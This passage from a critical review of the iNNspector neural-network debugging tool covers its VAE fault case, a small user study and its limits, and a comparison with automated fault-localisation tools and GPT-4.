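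Tracing the fault from the skew score to the layer graph is the best demonstration of the system, because each step narrows the search and the last one reveals something the developer can fix. The developer still has to know that `z_mean` must produce negative numbers, since the same histogram would be normal for a hidden layer. The authors write that retraining proved that the correction worked, but they give no figures, and participants in their later study saw no major improvement.

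In the developer's account that this case is based on, the fault was also harder to spot because it was a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. If it multiplies them by 0.3, a standard normal variable ends up with a skew of about 1.14, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary ReLU. The histogram would still contain negative values, so the developer would have to notice a lopsided curve instead of a sharp edge at zero.

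## How well iNNspector helps developers find faults

Spinner and colleagues tested iNNspector with four people to find out whether it works as a universal debugging tool, how usable and effective it is, and what still needed improvement. All four had studied information science to master's level. P1, P2 and P4 had specialised in deep learning, with several years of experience in research and industry, while P3 knew it only from university. P1 and P4 had also taken part in the earlier interviews, so the system they were judging was based partly on their own wishes.

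Each session lasted about two hours. Participants first described how they normally work and commented on the ideas behind the system. After a guided tour of the interface, they worked through the use cases with MNIST models that the researchers had already trained. A handout described the tasks. Participants worked mostly on their own and thought aloud, but the researchers answered questions and helped them find tools when needed. The sessions ended with a questionnaire and an open discussion.

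### What the participants managed and thought

All four reached the goals of the first two cases, choosing a classifier for a small device and balancing the losses of a VAE. The questionnaire used seven-point scales, which the authors mostly translate into words:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in earlier interviews | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Minutes for cases 1 and 2 | 40 | 36 | 22 | 30 |
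| Frustration | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Effort | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Easier access to data | Great | Great | Great | Very great |
| Time saved in daily work | Good | Neutral | Very high | Good |
| Universality | Okay | Good | Good | Very high |
| Would use it at work | Probably | Probably | If developing models | Probably |

The participants called the system "intuitive" or "very usable", and all of them easily got used to the levels, the filters and the widget groups. They rated its effectiveness between okay and good.

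The time savings are less certain. P3 gave the highest rating but doesn't regularly work with deep learning. P3 also finished fastest, with a shallower analysis than the others. P2, an experienced developer, couldn't yet say whether iNNspector would save time. Nobody repeated the tasks with their usual tools, so these ratings compare iNNspector with a workflow participants had to imagine. The models were also already set up for inspection, and P3 pointed out that the time saved depends on how long this setup takes.

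The paper is inconsistent about whether iNNspector reduced effort compared with the usual workflow. It lists P4 among the participants who saw an improvement, then describes P4 as the only sceptic. The chart in Spinner's thesis shows that P4 gave the lowest rating, so the list should probably have named P1 instead of P4.

P1, P2 and P4 found the system complex and thought they would need training to use all of it. P2 also worried about mental overload, because iNNspector shows many things at once while a code notebook goes step by step. P1, P3 and P4 wanted better icons and descriptions. The most common request was for a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier mistakes each class for another, and the authors added one after the study. They also fixed a memory leak that had slowed P2's session. P1 ran into a bug in the panel for selecting classes, but the authors don't mention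 fixing it.

P4 wanted the confusion matrix for case 2, which is odd because a VAE outputs images rather than class labels. Spinner and colleagues also mention use cases 2 to 4, although they describe only three cases. The tasks in the study may therefore have differed somewhat from the published cases.

### Finding a fault with the answer at hand

The third case, about the stray ReLU in a VAE, comes closest to a test of fault finding. But it was optional, and the participants were given the corrected model along with the faulty one, so they didn't have to find the mistake from the faulty model alone. They were asked what might be wrong with the old version, what had changed in the new one and why the change solved the problem. The participants compared the two architectures and found the difference.

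Participants had both versions of the model, which made this task much easier than the one in the published story, where the developer has only the faulty VAE and uses the skew score to narrow down the possible causes. Anyone who can read the graphs will eventually spot the difference between the two versions, even without understanding the fault. Participants also knew from the question that the change was an improvement. The result does support the tree of models, which exists to help developers compare a model with its parent, but an ordinary text comparison of the two training scripts would have revealed the same change.

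The participants did not see a major improvement in the corrected model. The authors suggest that both versions produced blurry reconstructions because the code had only ten entries. This may be right, but removing the ReLU on the means should still change the distribution of the codes, because a ReLU rules out negative means. The authors had also set up their VAEs to log the reconstruction loss and the KL divergence separately, so they could have compared the two versions numerically, but they report neither figure.

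Spinner and colleagues write that retraining "proves the refinement's success", and their abstract describes the use cases and the study as "proving its effectiveness and usability". The study is reasonable evidence of usability. To test effectiveness, they would have had to hide different faults in several networks, mix in some healthy ones, and count the faults found and false alarms raised by developers using iNNspector and by developers using their normal tools. False alarms matter because the skew score also highlights healthy layers.

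The small number of participants is also a problem. If only half of all developers could solve the first two cases, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that four out of four succeeded.

Small studies are good at finding common flaws in an interface. If a flaw affects half of all users, the chance that at least one of four people encounters it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. For a flaw that affects one user in ten, the chance is only about 34 per cent. The study was useful in this way, since it found two bugs, a missing tool and some confusing icons. A controlled experiment at that stage might mostly have measured the effects of the memory leak. It would also have been harder to organise, because participants need time to learn the system and can't search for the same fault twice with different tools.

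### Tools with measured results

Software engineers have measured fault finding directly, mostly for automated tools. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, tested four older tools and the language model GPT-4 on 22 faulty programs. Nine came from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The other thirteen were working classifiers of digits, photographs or news articles, each given one deliberate fault, such as a change to the learning rate, the loss function or the initial weights.

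Kim and colleagues scored each tool on two measures. Recall is the share of the actual faults that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its suggestions that are correct. For example, one of the forum programs had the wrong activation function, loss function and learning rate. UMLAUT found two of these and suggested nothing else, so its recall was 0.67 and its precision was 1. The averages over all 22 programs were:

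| Tool | How it works | Recall | Precision | Recall with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Classifiers trained on sound and faulty networks | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Rules for values recorded during training | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Neuralint | 23 rules applied to the program without training it | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | Ten checks of data, architecture and settings | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
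| GPT-4 | Reads the program and lists likely faults | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The last column comes from a further experiment, in which Kim and colleagues changed the settings of the faulty programs step by step and looked for other versions that performed at least as well as the known correction. They found an average of 69 alternatives for the artificial faults and 28 for the real ones. A better score after a change therefore doesn't prove that the developer had the right diagnosis. This also applies to the supposed bottleneck in iNNspector's first use case.

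GPT-4 did much better than the older tools, but it usually left the developer with several possibilities to check. It gave 6.5 answers per program on average, and only 58 per cent of them pointed to a specific type of fault. Its recall was perfect on the artificial faults and 0.62 on the real ones. The Stack Overflow posts are public, so some of them may have been in its training data. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably do better.

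Every program in the test was faulty, so the results don't show how often these tools wrongly flag a healthy network. None of the programs was a VAE, and none of the known faults was an activation function added to a layer that should have none, so the results also don't show how the tools would handle iNNspector's stray ReLU.

Kim and colleagues also tested automatic repair. Random search over the settings often beat the most advanced repair tool from software engineering, though the GPT models did better than either. This makes the trial and error of the developers in Spinner's interviews look more reasonable.

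Another tool, DEFault, explains its diagnosis by ranking a program's features by how much they contributed to it. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a test on 52 real faulty programs, seven of which had faults in their layers. DEFault ranked the correct cause first for four of those seven and in the top five for six. With only seven cases, one different result would change the success rate by 14 percentage points.

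The closest precedent for a user study of iNNspector is the one done for UMLAUT. According to Kim and colleagues, UMLAUT's creators put six bugs into two deep learning systems and recruited 15 participants, mainly to learn whether developers found the tool useful. A similar design would have suited iNNspector, although it needs more participants and preparation.

Language models also compete with iNNspector less directly, by writing debugging code on request. P4 complained in the study that developers had to choose between building their own low-level tools and using TensorBoard's very general statistics. iNNspector fills that gap with ready-made charts. But in interviews for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), one practitioner preferred to "ask ChatGPT to write code" and refine it over several prompts, despite knowing about existing tools. Others relied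 on print statements, structured logs and small tests. iNNspector's charts save less work if a developer can get a one-off histogram from a language model.

iNNspector would still have the advantage of its saved record of training. It could also help developers check a language model's suggestions. If GPT-4 lists six possible faults and one is a misplaced activation function, the layer graph and a histogram could confirm or rule it out in a minute or two. Spinner and colleagues did not test such a combination.

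### Larger networks and language models

All the models in the use cases and the study were small networks for MNIST. Spinner and colleagues expect both the tree of models and the architecture graphs to become unmanageable in larger experiments, and several participants also raised the problem of information overload. The authors plan to group models that differ in only one setting and to collapse repeated blocks of layers into a single symbol. They also plan to add a tool that aligns two architectures and highlights the differences, a comparison participants had to make by eye in the third case.

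iNNspector's reliance on Keras also limits who can use it. PyTorch users would need a different recorder or a different tool, such as *Comgra*'s library. Developers can add new charts, but they have to write them in React and TypeScript, which people who train networks in Python may never have used. The authors want to let developers use simple configuration files instead.

iNNspector lacks views needed for language models, such as displays of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly a model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. Spinner and colleagues think building these displays into the architecture graph would be useful, but leave this for later.

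Spinner thinks the problems of language models lie mainly in their data and outputs, so the thesis presents a separate tool for these models, generAItor, which shows how a language model generates its text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Beam search turns these probabilities into text by keeping the k most probable sequences at each step. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. With k = 1, the search keeps only A and produces a sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With k = 2, it also keeps B and finds a sequence with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

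generAItor displays the tree of candidates with their probabilities, whereas a chat window shows only the final text. Users can explore the alternatives, edit the text and train the model further on their corrections. They can also vary a prompt, for example by swapping one name for another, and compare the resulting trees for signs of bias. Spinner's team studied generAItor with six non-experts and four computational linguists.

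generAItor covers only half of Spinner's argument, because it shows outputs but not the training data that supposedly matter most. Spinner acknowledges that fixing the defects it reveals takes other tools, which can examine the training data, the architecture or the way the model splits text into tokens. It also compares different prompts but not different models, so it has no counterpart to iNNspector's tree of models.

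Recent research suggests that faults in language models can come from sources other than data and outputs. *Plumbline* (2026), a paper on checking that language models train correctly, cites the tool nnTrace for silent bugs in training spread over many machines. Deep learning libraries can also cause faults. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent library bugs into nine categories, including wrong gradients, and describes a universal check for all of them as infeasible. An iNNspector user could look for the cause of such a bug in the model's architecture when the fault is in the library.

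Other faults arise in the software around the model. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in LLM agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools. A view of layers and neurons would do little to help developers find mistakes in the code that connects the model to its tools.

### Code, publication and uptake

Spinner and colleagues describe iNNspector as released open-source software in the introduction to their preprint, but in the conclusion they say they will release it when the work is published. A search found no public repository, although the code may be available under another name. The team did publish the source code of explAIner in a repository.

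Spinner and colleagues submitted the iNNspector preprint on 25 July 2024. Its online record lists no other version and no journal reference. Spinner's thesis also cites it only as a preprint, while explAIner and generAItor both appeared in journals. Two searches for later work that uses or cites iNNspector found nothing.

The study's most encouraging result is that three of the four participants would probably use iNNspector at work. One participant said it would have to run easily with their own models, so access to the code matters.
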